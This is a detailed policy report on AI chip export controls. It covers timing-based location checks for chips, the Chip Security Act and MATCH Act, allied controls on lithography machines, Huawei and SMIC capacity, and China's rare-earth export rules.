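The simplest location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne set out the idea in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group. The check has four steps:

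1. A trusted server, whose location is known, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server confirms the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip's key, and that nobody recorded it earlier.
4. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

The signal has to travel both ways, so the greatest possible distance is

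distance = 300 km × (reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

Suppose an operator in Johor, Malaysia, has bought a chip, and the trusted server is in nearby Singapore. Hainan, the large island off China's south coast, is about 2,000 kilometres from the server. A chip there would take at least 13.3 milliseconds to reply, however good its connection.

| Reply time | Greatest possible distance | What it proves |
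|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | The chip is not in China and could be in Johor |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | The chip is not in China, but may not be in Malaysia |
| 25 milliseconds | 3,750 km | Very little: it could be in southern China, or in Johor on a slow connection |

The limits in the table are higher than the chip's actual distance, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum and cables rarely run straight. The time the chip takes to sign the number also raises the limit. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres, so the servers should be within a few hundred kilometres of the data centres they check. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

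Someone hiding a chip's location can delay its reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. The check can therefore prove that a chip is outside China but not that it is inside. A late or missing reply only helps an inspector decide where to look first. A reply may also be missing because the chip has broken, or because its operator has switched it off or keeps it on a network with no outside connection for ordinary security reasons.

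This method works only if the key stays secret. If someone extracted it, another device near the server could respond in place of a chip that was somewhere else. Extracting keys from one modern chip is difficult and doing it for thousands would be much harder, but a government might manage it. Ansari argues that nobody can make a chip fully tamper-proof, so such hardware should aim to make tampering evident, like the seals that international nuclear inspectors use.

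The check also cannot identify who is using the chips. If Megaspeed's chips were all in Malaysia and Indonesia, a server in Singapore could have confirmed that every day without anyone counting them, but it could not have shown whether a company in Beijing was renting them.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers install to monitor the performance and health of chips across their data centres. This monitoring can indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review.

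Huang was less cautious a year later, when his Senate statement presented Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He also told the senators that not every customer or country would accept it. This seriously limits a voluntary tool, because smugglers will leave it off. It could still be useful if Nvidia refused to sell to anyone who declined it, but that would be a large commercial step for a company that wants governments around the world as customers.

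Nvidia has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. These may help it screen customers, which requires no new technology.

### More ambitious mechanisms

Some researchers want chips to report their location, and also to report or limit how much computing they do. Ansari reviews 20 such mechanisms and rates each from "currently deployable" to "speculative". More broadly, he argues that export controls rely on somebody being able to verify the end user and detect diversion after a sale, but provide no way to do either.

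The H100 already contains counters that record its operations, power use and memory traffic, but engineers built them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's basic software can access them. One proposal would replace them with small security blocks that use up an allowance as the chip works and stop it when the allowance runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Nobody has published a working prototype. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. It would be easier to protect, but it might slow the chip down.

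Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full metering, and another four years to get it into enough chips. A location check could be ready much sooner, because Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already hold secret keys and can sign messages with them.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored it in the Senate, and the House sponsors included Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist. The original bill would have required location verification within 180 days.

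A House committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes and criticises it in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. This version gives the commerce secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has diverted the chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. Inspections of the buyer's site or companies' statements about where their chips are can serve as the mechanism instead of a location signal.

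The Commerce Department chooses among these, so the same act could lead to very different systems. BIS could check a million chips in a day if the department required timed signals, but if it accepted company statements, the act would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, also rightly notes that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or unannounced, which gives a dishonest operator time to prepare.

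Nvidia and AMD lobbied the Trump administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions in the annual defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). After the hearings, lawmakers supported the export-control package partly because of bipartisan criticism of Huang, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the defence bill now includes the Chip Security Act. If the bill becomes law before the new year, a one-year deadline would fall in late 2027.

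The industry's technical objection has weakened. In a March 2026 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence three months earlier, so it evidently thought that some kind of tracking was possible. Foster also says that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. The association has a stronger case that the requirements are untested, since no one has tried such tracking on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to defeat it.

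### The accusation of back doors

Nvidia's other objection is about trust. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. The regulator also said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. The proposal was causing Nvidia trouble in China before Congress had voted on it.

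Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in August 2025 that the company's chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware and should never have them. He argued that a hidden control is a weakness anyone might find, including criminals and hostile governments. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip that let the government read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and many users distrusted it anyway.

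Supporters of location checks answer that a chip can sign a random number without letting anyone control it or read its data, and that the function would be public, whereas a back door is secret. These are good replies for a simple location check, but they work less well for some supporters' wider plans. Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which is close to what Nvidia means by a kill switch. Buyers in China, India or France could reasonably wonder whether location checks would lead to blocking chips from starting up.

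The Chinese government objected again in July 2026, when senators moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the defence bill. It called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The act could also complicate the legal trade, because its March wording covers any controlled chip that goes to a foreign country, which would include H200s licensed for sale to China. Chinese officials have questioned Nvidia over an alleged tracking function in the H20. If the act passed, they would have to decide whether to admit chips that American law required to have one.

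## Chipmaking machines: the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

Licences and location checks apply to chips that non-Chinese companies make, but not to Huawei's AI chips, which SMIC makes in China. SMIC's fabs run largely on non-Chinese machines, so the US government has tried to control those machines as well.

The United States cannot keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China on its own. No American company makes lithography machines for advanced chips. Digital Today's *US Congress introduces bill to tighten chip tool export controls to China* notes that China has bought its best lithography machines mainly from ASML, and some from Nikon. Tokyo Electron competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition machines, and it sells most of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material. If BIS stops Lam from selling SMIC an etching machine and the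 Japanese government lets Tokyo Electron sell one, SMIC still gets a machine and Lam loses the order.

### What an older machine can do

ASML's EUV machines print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer wavelengths. The most capable DUV machines, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometre light and pass it through a film of water just above the wafer. ASML sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV machines in 2025, according to China Money Network's *Dutch Minister Heads to Washington to Challenge China Chip Restrictions* (2026).

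The finest line that a machine can print in a single exposure is roughly

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. It is 1.35 for an immersion machine and 0.33 for most EUV machines. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and is about 0.3 in good factories. These values give a smallest feature size of about 43 nanometres for immersion DUV and 12 nanometres for EUV.

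The densest wiring on a "7-nanometre" chip has lines about 20 nanometres wide (the 7 is only a label). An EUV machine can print these lines in one exposure. Immersion DUV machines can't, but SMIC can use them to print the pattern in two or more exposures, a method called multi-patterning. Each exposure has to line up with the one before, and engineers call the alignment error overlay. An error of 5 nanometres uses up a quarter of the gap between two wires. Overlay therefore determines which DUV machines are suitable for making advanced chips, and several export rules use it to set their limits.

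Multi-patterning also adds etching and deposition steps, each of which takes time and can introduce defects. A chipmaker without EUV therefore needs more etching and deposition machines, which Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron sell.

### From a private refusal to three sets of rules

SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, and the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship it. American officials then lobbied the Dutch for more than a year to stop the sale. When the licence ran out in mid-2019, the Dutch government did not renew it. The legal basis already existed, because EUV machines were on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, and the government announced no new policy. Reuters revealed the American pressure in January 2020. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirms that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

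The American rules of October 2022 went much further. BIS required licences for American machines bound for Chinese fabs that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory above certain densities. The rule on "U.S. persons" applied to the same fabs, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from them within days. Lam expected to lose $2–2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. The US government had not first secured matching rules from the Netherlands and Japan, so ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling.

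Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023. They published no text, so outsiders can only infer from the later rules what each government promised. Secrecy let the Dutch and Japanese governments present their controls as national decisions and avoid naming China. But it left all three governments without an agreed document to consult when they disagreed about older machines.

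The Dutch rule of 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better, which left out two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over exports of these two models to advanced Chinese fabs. It did so by raising its own overlay limit to 2.4 nanometres and covering machines with any American content. BIS decided on these exports from the Netherlands for almost a year, until the Dutch government took over the decision again in September 2024 by requiring its own licence for both models. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its financial results.

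In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made chipmaking machines, but it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes this as a pattern in which the United States tightened its rules first and gave the two allies time to follow.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
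| Main rules began | October 2022 | September 2023, extended in 2024 and 2025 | July 2023 |
| How they work | Lists of machines, plus controls on particular fabs and companies | A list of machines, with a licence for each export outside the EU | A list of 23 types of equipment, with easier terms for 42 countries |
| Immersion DUV machines | Overlay up to 2.4 nanometres, if bound for advanced fabs | The NXT:1970i and all later models | Machines for advanced chips |
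| Named target | China and other countries of concern | None | None |
| Servicing | A licence for Americans who support advanced Chinese fabs | Licences for certain parts, software and technology | No equivalent of the American rule on engineers |

US export controls now differ most from Dutch and Japanese ones on servicing. A Lam engineer needs a licence to repair an etching machine in one of SMIC's advanced fabs, while a Japanese engineer may be free to repair a Tokyo Electron machine in the same fab. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) calls this "Allied Asymmetry". FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that favours tighter controls, argues that because Dutch and Japanese rules don't match US ones, Chinese chipmakers can import hundreds of older DUV machines and use them to make advanced chips by multi-patterning.

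### China's share of sales

The table gives China's share of each company's revenue, rounded and based on company accounts, to show how much business is at stake. Financial years are labelled by the calendar year in which they end. They end in December for ASML, March for Tokyo Electron, October for Applied Materials and June for Lam.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 14% | 26% | 36% | 33% |
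| Tokyo Electron | 28% | 24% | 44% | 42% |
| Applied Materials | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research | 31% | 26% | 42% | 34% |

All four companies became more dependent on China after the controls began. Chinese chipmakers were buying machines ahead of further restrictions and building many fabs for older kinds of chip, which the rules mostly didn't cover. SEMI, the equipment industry's association, put Chinese spending on chipmaking machines at almost $50 billion in 2024, 35% more than the year before.

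The foreign companies gained more than the American ones. Between 2022 and 2025, China's share rose by 19 percentage points at ASML and 14 at Tokyo Electron, but by only 2 at Applied Materials and 3 at Lam. This partly supports the American complaint. ASML's rise is weak evidence because ASML has no American competitor and was filling old Chinese orders. Tokyo Electron and Lam are a better comparison because they sell similar machines.

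The boom has since faded, at least for ASML. China now accounts for about a fifth of its revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to end the allies' exemptions. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make the relevant machines 150 days to match American controls. After that, BIS would have to apply American law to their companies' machines.

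The original U.S. House of Representatives text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) contains two kinds of control. The first covers shipments to anywhere in China of specific machines that China cannot yet make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. These include all immersion DUV machines, "regardless of overlay", and tools for etching and filling the vertical connections in stacked memory. BIS would have to refuse sales of all these immersion machines, which would end the argument about which ASML models are too advanced to sell.

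The second kind covers particular factories, whatever the machine. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Baumgartner's office, lists all fabs run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The House text also covers any factory that one of these companies has ever owned or controlled, any that belongs to a Chinese toolmaker, and any whose owner has a joint development agreement with one of them. For example, a company that makes simple chips for cars could lose its supply of machines because it once signed a research contract with SMIC.

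This text also defines servicing broadly, to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance". An engineer in the Netherlands could therefore need a licence to give advice by telephone.

The bill would cover foreign machines that contain any American content or any chip presumed to come from a factory that uses American technology. Nearly all advanced chipmaking machines contain such chips. According to ChinaTalk, the United States could fine a company that ignored the rule, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. Losing that technology would be particularly serious for ASML, whose subsidiary Cymer designs and makes light sources in San Diego.

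Suppose the bill became law on 31 December 2026 with the House text's timetable:

1. By 1 March 2027, American officials would list the machines and factories concerned.
2. By 31 March they would brief Congress on their talks with allies.
3. By 30 May they would either certify that all the allied suppliers had matched the controls or name those that had not. BIS and the other agencies would then have to extend American controls to exports from the countries named.
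4. They could postpone this once, until 28 August at the latest, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply.
5. At the end of 2031 the law would expire.

An ally's controls would need only "the same practical effect" as the American rules, not the same wording. If the ally complied later, American officials could lift their controls on its companies.

Congress has changed some details of the MATCH Act since April. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which work at very low temperatures and help make tall stacks of memory. On 8 December the House and Senate put identical MATCH Act language into their drafts of the annual defence bill, alongside the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH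 Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that this version keeps the 150 days and the five-year limit, requires a licence for servicing at Chinese chip factories, and exempts factories in China whose owners are not Chinese. The exemption spares Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory in China.

As late as the morning of 8 December, IO+ reported that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill was too broad and might be delayed until 2027. But the Nvidia affair had helped the bill's supporters. China Money Network reported that on the same day the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working for Megaspeed had conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China.

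### Dutch, Japanese and industry objections

The Dutch government objects above all to the principle of extraterritorial measures, which its foreign ministry called "unacceptable between partners" in November. It prefers to consider licences case by case. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements. His trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington on 9 December for two days of talks, which ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) described as a last attempt to stop the bill. Sjoerdsma had also gone in June, when he seemed mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The Netherlands joined the American-led chip coalition Pax Silica in the same week as that visit, as *US Secures Netherlands for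 Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) reported.

The European Commission has taken the Dutch side. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. But the allies have been consulting since before 2023 and still have not closed the gap on servicing, which weakens the Dutch argument. American sponsors can reasonably ask how much longer they should wait, though a five-month deadline is very short for a government that must write and publish its own rule.

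The bill would affect Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon, so Japan has at least as many companies at risk as the Netherlands, but Dutch ministers have led the public opposition. Japanese officials have previously been wary of provoking China. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that China had threatened to retaliate if Japan tightened its controls, and that Toyota had told Japanese officials it feared losing access to critical minerals.

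ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). These figures look too high for servicing alone, because servicing and upgrades bring in about a quarter of ASML's revenue worldwide, and China would have to account for more than half of that. Dassen's estimate probably includes lost machine sales as well. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the loss from a ban on both sales and servicing at up to $9 billion.

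China also has rules that allow it to punish companies for obeying foreign laws of this kind, and ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the bill could provoke Chinese retaliation.

Under the bill, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam and KLA would no longer lose orders to Tokyo Electron because of unequal rules, but its wider definitions would also bar them from supplying some Chinese customers they can legally supply now. The three companies earned about $19 billion in China in 2025.

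American officials license Nvidia's H200 for sale to China but want to keep older DUV lithography machines out of the country. A government could sensibly do both, because an H200 becomes obsolete within several years, whereas a fab can use a lithography machine for twenty years or more to make chips that no foreign government can withhold. The policies therefore conflict less than some European critics think, but the critics are right that European companies would bear much of the cost of withholding the machines, and that Nvidia collects most of the revenue from selling the H200.

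### Ordering chips from a foreign foundry

A Chinese company that cannot get advanced chips from a Chinese fab can try to order them from TSMC. American rules have prevented Huawei from doing so openly since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI chips and found a processor that TSMC had made. The order had apparently come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo.

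In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's AI chips. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two, so TSMC may have unknowingly made enough for a million of these chips.

In response, BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025. As described earlier, the rule makes a foundry presume that any processor made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip, unless BIS trusts the designer or the finished unit has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

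Small designers without approved status relied mainly on the transistor count, according to a South Korean electronics newspaper (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). BIS had approved 24 packaging companies worldwide to attest to the count, including Samsung and five other South Korean companies.

The November 2026 rule stopped some designers from using the count to overcome the presumption. If a designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country in the same control groups, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, only BIS's approval or authorisation of the designer can now overcome it. Morrison Foerster confirm that the change depends on the location of the designer or its parent, not on the chip.

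BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia and splitting a large AI chip into smaller ones. A designer could, for example, divide an 84-billion-transistor chip into three separately packaged units of 28 billion, order them from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea, and connect them on a circuit board. Each unit would fall within the transistor limit. The result would be slower than a single package, because signals travel more slowly between packages, but it could still be useful.

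The change also affects honest designers. Suppose a Malaysian company wants 10,000 car processors, each with 8 billion transistors. Previously, its foundry or packager could have counted the transistors. Now the company needs approved status, or the foundry must treat the processors as AI chips and apply for a licence. According to the Korean report, Samsung's foundry and the South Korean packaging companies will suffer. BIS's new test is broader than the precise transistor count, which missed part of the problem. But it depends on paperwork, and a company's ownership is much harder to verify than a transistor count because front companies are set up to hide it.

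### How much SMIC and Huawei can make

Huawei surprised American officials in August 2023 with a phone that contained a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. It showed that SMIC could make such chips in commercial quantities without EUV. How many AI chips it can make is less clear, and the best-known estimates date from 2025:

- In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield for Huawei's Ascend 910C, the share of chips that work, had reached nearly 40%, about double the figure a year earlier.
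- In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.
- In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026.

Huawei's plan to make 600,000 910C chips a year would require 37,500 wafers a year, or about 3,100 a month, at a yield of 40%. Each chip contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and a standard wafer has room for about 80 dies. At that yield, 32 of them work, which is enough for 16 chips. At a yield of 20%, the plan would require 6,250 wafers a month. Huawei's actual production may have differed from the plan.

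Outside estimates of SMIC's capacity for advanced wafers at the end of 2025 ran as high as 50,000 a month. Even at half that capacity, Huawei's plan would need only about an eighth of the wafers at the higher yield. SMIC also has to supply processors for Huawei's phones, and low yields make every chip expensive. But the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production is more likely to be a shortage of high-bandwidth memory than of lithography machines.

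Huawei's chip sales in 2025 don't necessarily show what SMIC can make, because Huawei also had a stock of dies made by TSMC. Two million dies would be enough for five times as many 910Cs as Kessler thought Huawei could make that year.

The 910C is also weaker than Nvidia's chips. It performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, roughly four-fifths of the H200's. The 600,000 chips that Huawei planned would have the combined TPP of about 475,000 H200s. In November 2026, Chinese officials were reportedly leaving more H200s than that in storage in Hong Kong.

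### A longer lead or faster substitution?

Supporters of the equipment controls say the controls preserve a lead. Huawei's phones allow a rough check, because the company bought its processors from TSMC until 2020 and then turned to SMIC. Its first phone with a 7-nanometre TSMC processor went on sale in 2018, and its first with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in 2023. Huawei had a 5-nanometre processor from TSMC in 2020. SMIC's nearest equivalent appeared in late 2025, and TechInsights found it less dense than other companies' 5-nanometre chips. SMIC was therefore about five years behind TSMC in both cases. By late 2025, TSMC had begun making 2-nanometre chips.

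SMIC's steady lag behind TSMC is consistent with export controls having kept it from catching up. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, and with EUV it would very likely have had better yields and denser chips by now. But it might have stayed five years behind even without the controls, since Intel and Samsung have also struggled to keep up with TSMC, though they faced no such controls.

ASML's Dassen said in October that limiting sales would push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster. There is good evidence for this in etching and deposition. The revenue of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, doubled from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024. Chinese fabs used to prefer proven foreign machines, which denied domestic toolmakers the experience they needed to improve. American controls gave the fabs a reason to try Chinese machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported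 that Chinese officials were also requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers.

The evidence is weaker in lithography, ASML's business. SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion machine in 2025. In December 2025, Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The controls surely helped to motivate these serious efforts, but China was trying to make lithography machines long before 2019, and its chipmakers have kept buying from ASML whenever they could. Selling them more machines might make the Chinese programme less urgent without ending it.

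Besides reducing sales, substitution would disperse the supply chain. As Barnett points out, this would make new AI chips much harder to track. American and Dutch licences would not apply to a complete Chinese supply chain. Barnett notes that new chip manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, but copying a known process may be quicker.

Stockpiles will delay the effect of a new sales ban. IO+ reported in November that CXMT and YMTC had bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so the MATCH Act's ban on new machines would hardly slow them before late 2029. The law would then have about two years left to run, and some analysts expect China to be able to make comparable immersion machines from around 2030. A servicing ban would work sooner. Without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+.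 If American controls took effect at the end of May 2027, yields would start to fall between mid and late 2028, unless Chinese engineers learned to maintain the machines themselves.

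## China's controls on chip materials and the trade truce

The motors that move a wafer inside an ASML machine need strong permanent magnets, and the best contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals whose supply Chinese companies dominate. Since 2023 the Chinese government has built its own export control system around such dependencies, modeled largely on American law. In October 2025 it claimed authority over some magnets that foreign companies make abroad with as little as 0.1% Chinese material by value. It suspended that rule a month later, when the United States suspended one of its own. Both suspensions end on 10 January 2027.

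### Where the materials go

China gets its leverage from materials that chipmakers and toolmakers use in small amounts. It has little control over the very pure silicon that makes up most of an AI processor.

| Material | Use in chips and chipmaking | China's approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Chips for power supplies and radio, and lasers that send data through optical cables | 98% of raw gallium |
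| Germanium | Layers of silicon-germanium in advanced transistors, and optical fibre | 60% of refined germanium |
| Antimony | An additive that makes silicon conduct, and flame retardants in circuit boards | Half of mine output |
| Rare earths | Magnets in motors and pumps, coatings inside etching machines, and some metal films on wafers | 91% of refining capacity |

The rare-earth figure is S&P Global's for 2024, as cited in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The other figures are US Geological Survey and industry estimates from around 2023, when the controls began.

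China's position in gallium and germanium comes more from refining than from geology. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium production and germanium mostly of zinc smelting, so many countries have the raw material. They stopped refining it because Chinese companies did it more cheaply. They could start again within several years, much sooner than anyone is likely to copy ASML's best machines, but that would be too late for a factory that runs out of gallium next month.

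### From licences to a ban

China announced its first controls on chip materials in July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its rule on immersion lithography machines. From August, companies needed a licence to export gallium or germanium to any country, and from September 2024 they needed one for antimony. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted about 140 companies. The next day China banned exports of all three metals to the United States.

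Some shipments got around the ban, much as some chips get around American export controls. Thailand and Mexico mine little antimony, but Reuters found that in the five months from December 2024 the United States imported about as much antimony oxide from them as in the previous three years combined.

Rare earths gave China more leverage. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong at high temperatures. It also barred Chinese companies from sending goods with military uses to 16 American entities. Licences came slowly, and within two months some European and Japanese carmakers had stopped production lines.

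The legal basis for these measures took years to build, although their timing makes them look like pure retaliation. China passed an export control law in 2020 and detailed regulations in 2024. CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* explains that Article 49 of those regulations already let the Commerce Ministry control Chinese goods after they had left the country.

### The 0.1% rule

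On 9 October 2025 the Commerce Ministry issued six notices, two of them jointly or alone with direct effects on rare earths abroad. Notice 61 was the most ambitious. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) counts four categories of magnets and seven of sputtering targets on its list. A sputtering target is a slab of material that a machine bombards with ions to coat a wafer with a thin film. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to send one of these products from one foreign country to another if

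value of the Chinese rare-earth materials ÷ value of the magnet or target ≥ 0.1%

Suppose a Japanese company makes a $200 magnet for a lithography machine and sells it to ASML. The magnet contains 10 grams of Chinese dysprosium, worth $3 at a price of $300 a kilogram. That is 1.5% of the magnet's value, 15 times the 0.1% threshold, so the company would need permission from Beijing to ship it to the Netherlands. Even 20 cents' worth of dysprosium, less than a gram, would trigger the requirement. The usual American test for foreign goods would cover the same magnet only if it contained more than $50 of controlled American content.

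It is less clear whether ASML would then need a Chinese licence to send the finished machine to TSMC. Jones Day and Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More* both apply the 0.1% test to the listed magnets and targets. But *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes the rule to cover foreign chip and AI equipment that contains these materials. On that reading, nearly every advanced chipmaking machine would come under Chinese law. China suspended the rule before this part took effect, so the question remains untested.

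Using American or Australian dysprosium would not always avoid the controls, because Notice 61 also covers listed items that foreigners produce with Chinese mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology. A companion measure, Notice 62, controls the technology itself. According to Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls*, it covers passing on know-how through teaching, joint research or employment, so a Chinese magnet engineer might need a licence to take a job abroad. This could slow foreign competitors for years. Even MP Materials, the leading American rare-earth producer, had help from the Chinese company Shenghe in developing its Californian mine, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*.

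Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* matches each of the two tests to an American equivalent. One of these is the foreign direct product rule, which lets BIS control an H100 made in Taiwan.

| | China's Notice 61 | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Content test | Chinese materials worth at least 0.1% of a listed magnet or target | More than 25% controlled American content for most destinations, with no minimum for certain chipmaking machines bound for China |
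| Technology test | Listed rare-earth items that depend on Chinese production technology | Listed goods that depend on American technology or tools |
| Why a foreign company would obey | It needs more Chinese rare earths | It needs more American machines, parts and software |
| Status in early December 2026 | Suspended | In force |

China's Commerce Ministry defended its controls as "an internationally common practice" (SMM, *Ministry of Commerce*). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) objects that, although their wording resembles that of other countries' controls, they cover many commercial goods without reference to national security uses. That is a fair criticism of the list, though US controls also cover commercial products such as the H100. Notice 61 did single out some uses. Officials would decide case by case on exports for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, memory with 256 or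 more layers, the machines that make either, and AI with military potential. Most of these uses resemble the targets of US chip controls.

Chinese officials would have found the rule hard to enforce abroad, since refined dysprosium is the same metal whichever country it comes from, so they planned to rely on paperwork. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* explains that each exporter would have to give its foreign customer a statement of the Chinese rules that applied to the goods. Those statements and the licence applications would also have given the ministry a good deal of information about who buys from whom, so China would have benefited from Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect" as the United States does.

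### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September 2025, ten days before the Chinese notices, BIS had released the Affiliates Rule, which was shorter than the notices but also very broad. The Entity List, the main American export blacklist, names companies individually. A listed company's subsidiaries were not automatically restricted, so the company could set up a new one and keep buying. The rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies.

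BIS adds together the stakes that listed companies hold in a firm. If one listed company owns 30% of a toolmaker in Shenzhen and another owns 25%, the total is 55% and an American exporter needs a licence to supply the toolmaker. If the first company cuts its stake to 24%, the total falls to 49% and the restriction no longer applies automatically. An exporter that knows of a large minority stake still has to investigate it, and BIS publishes no list of affiliates to check against.

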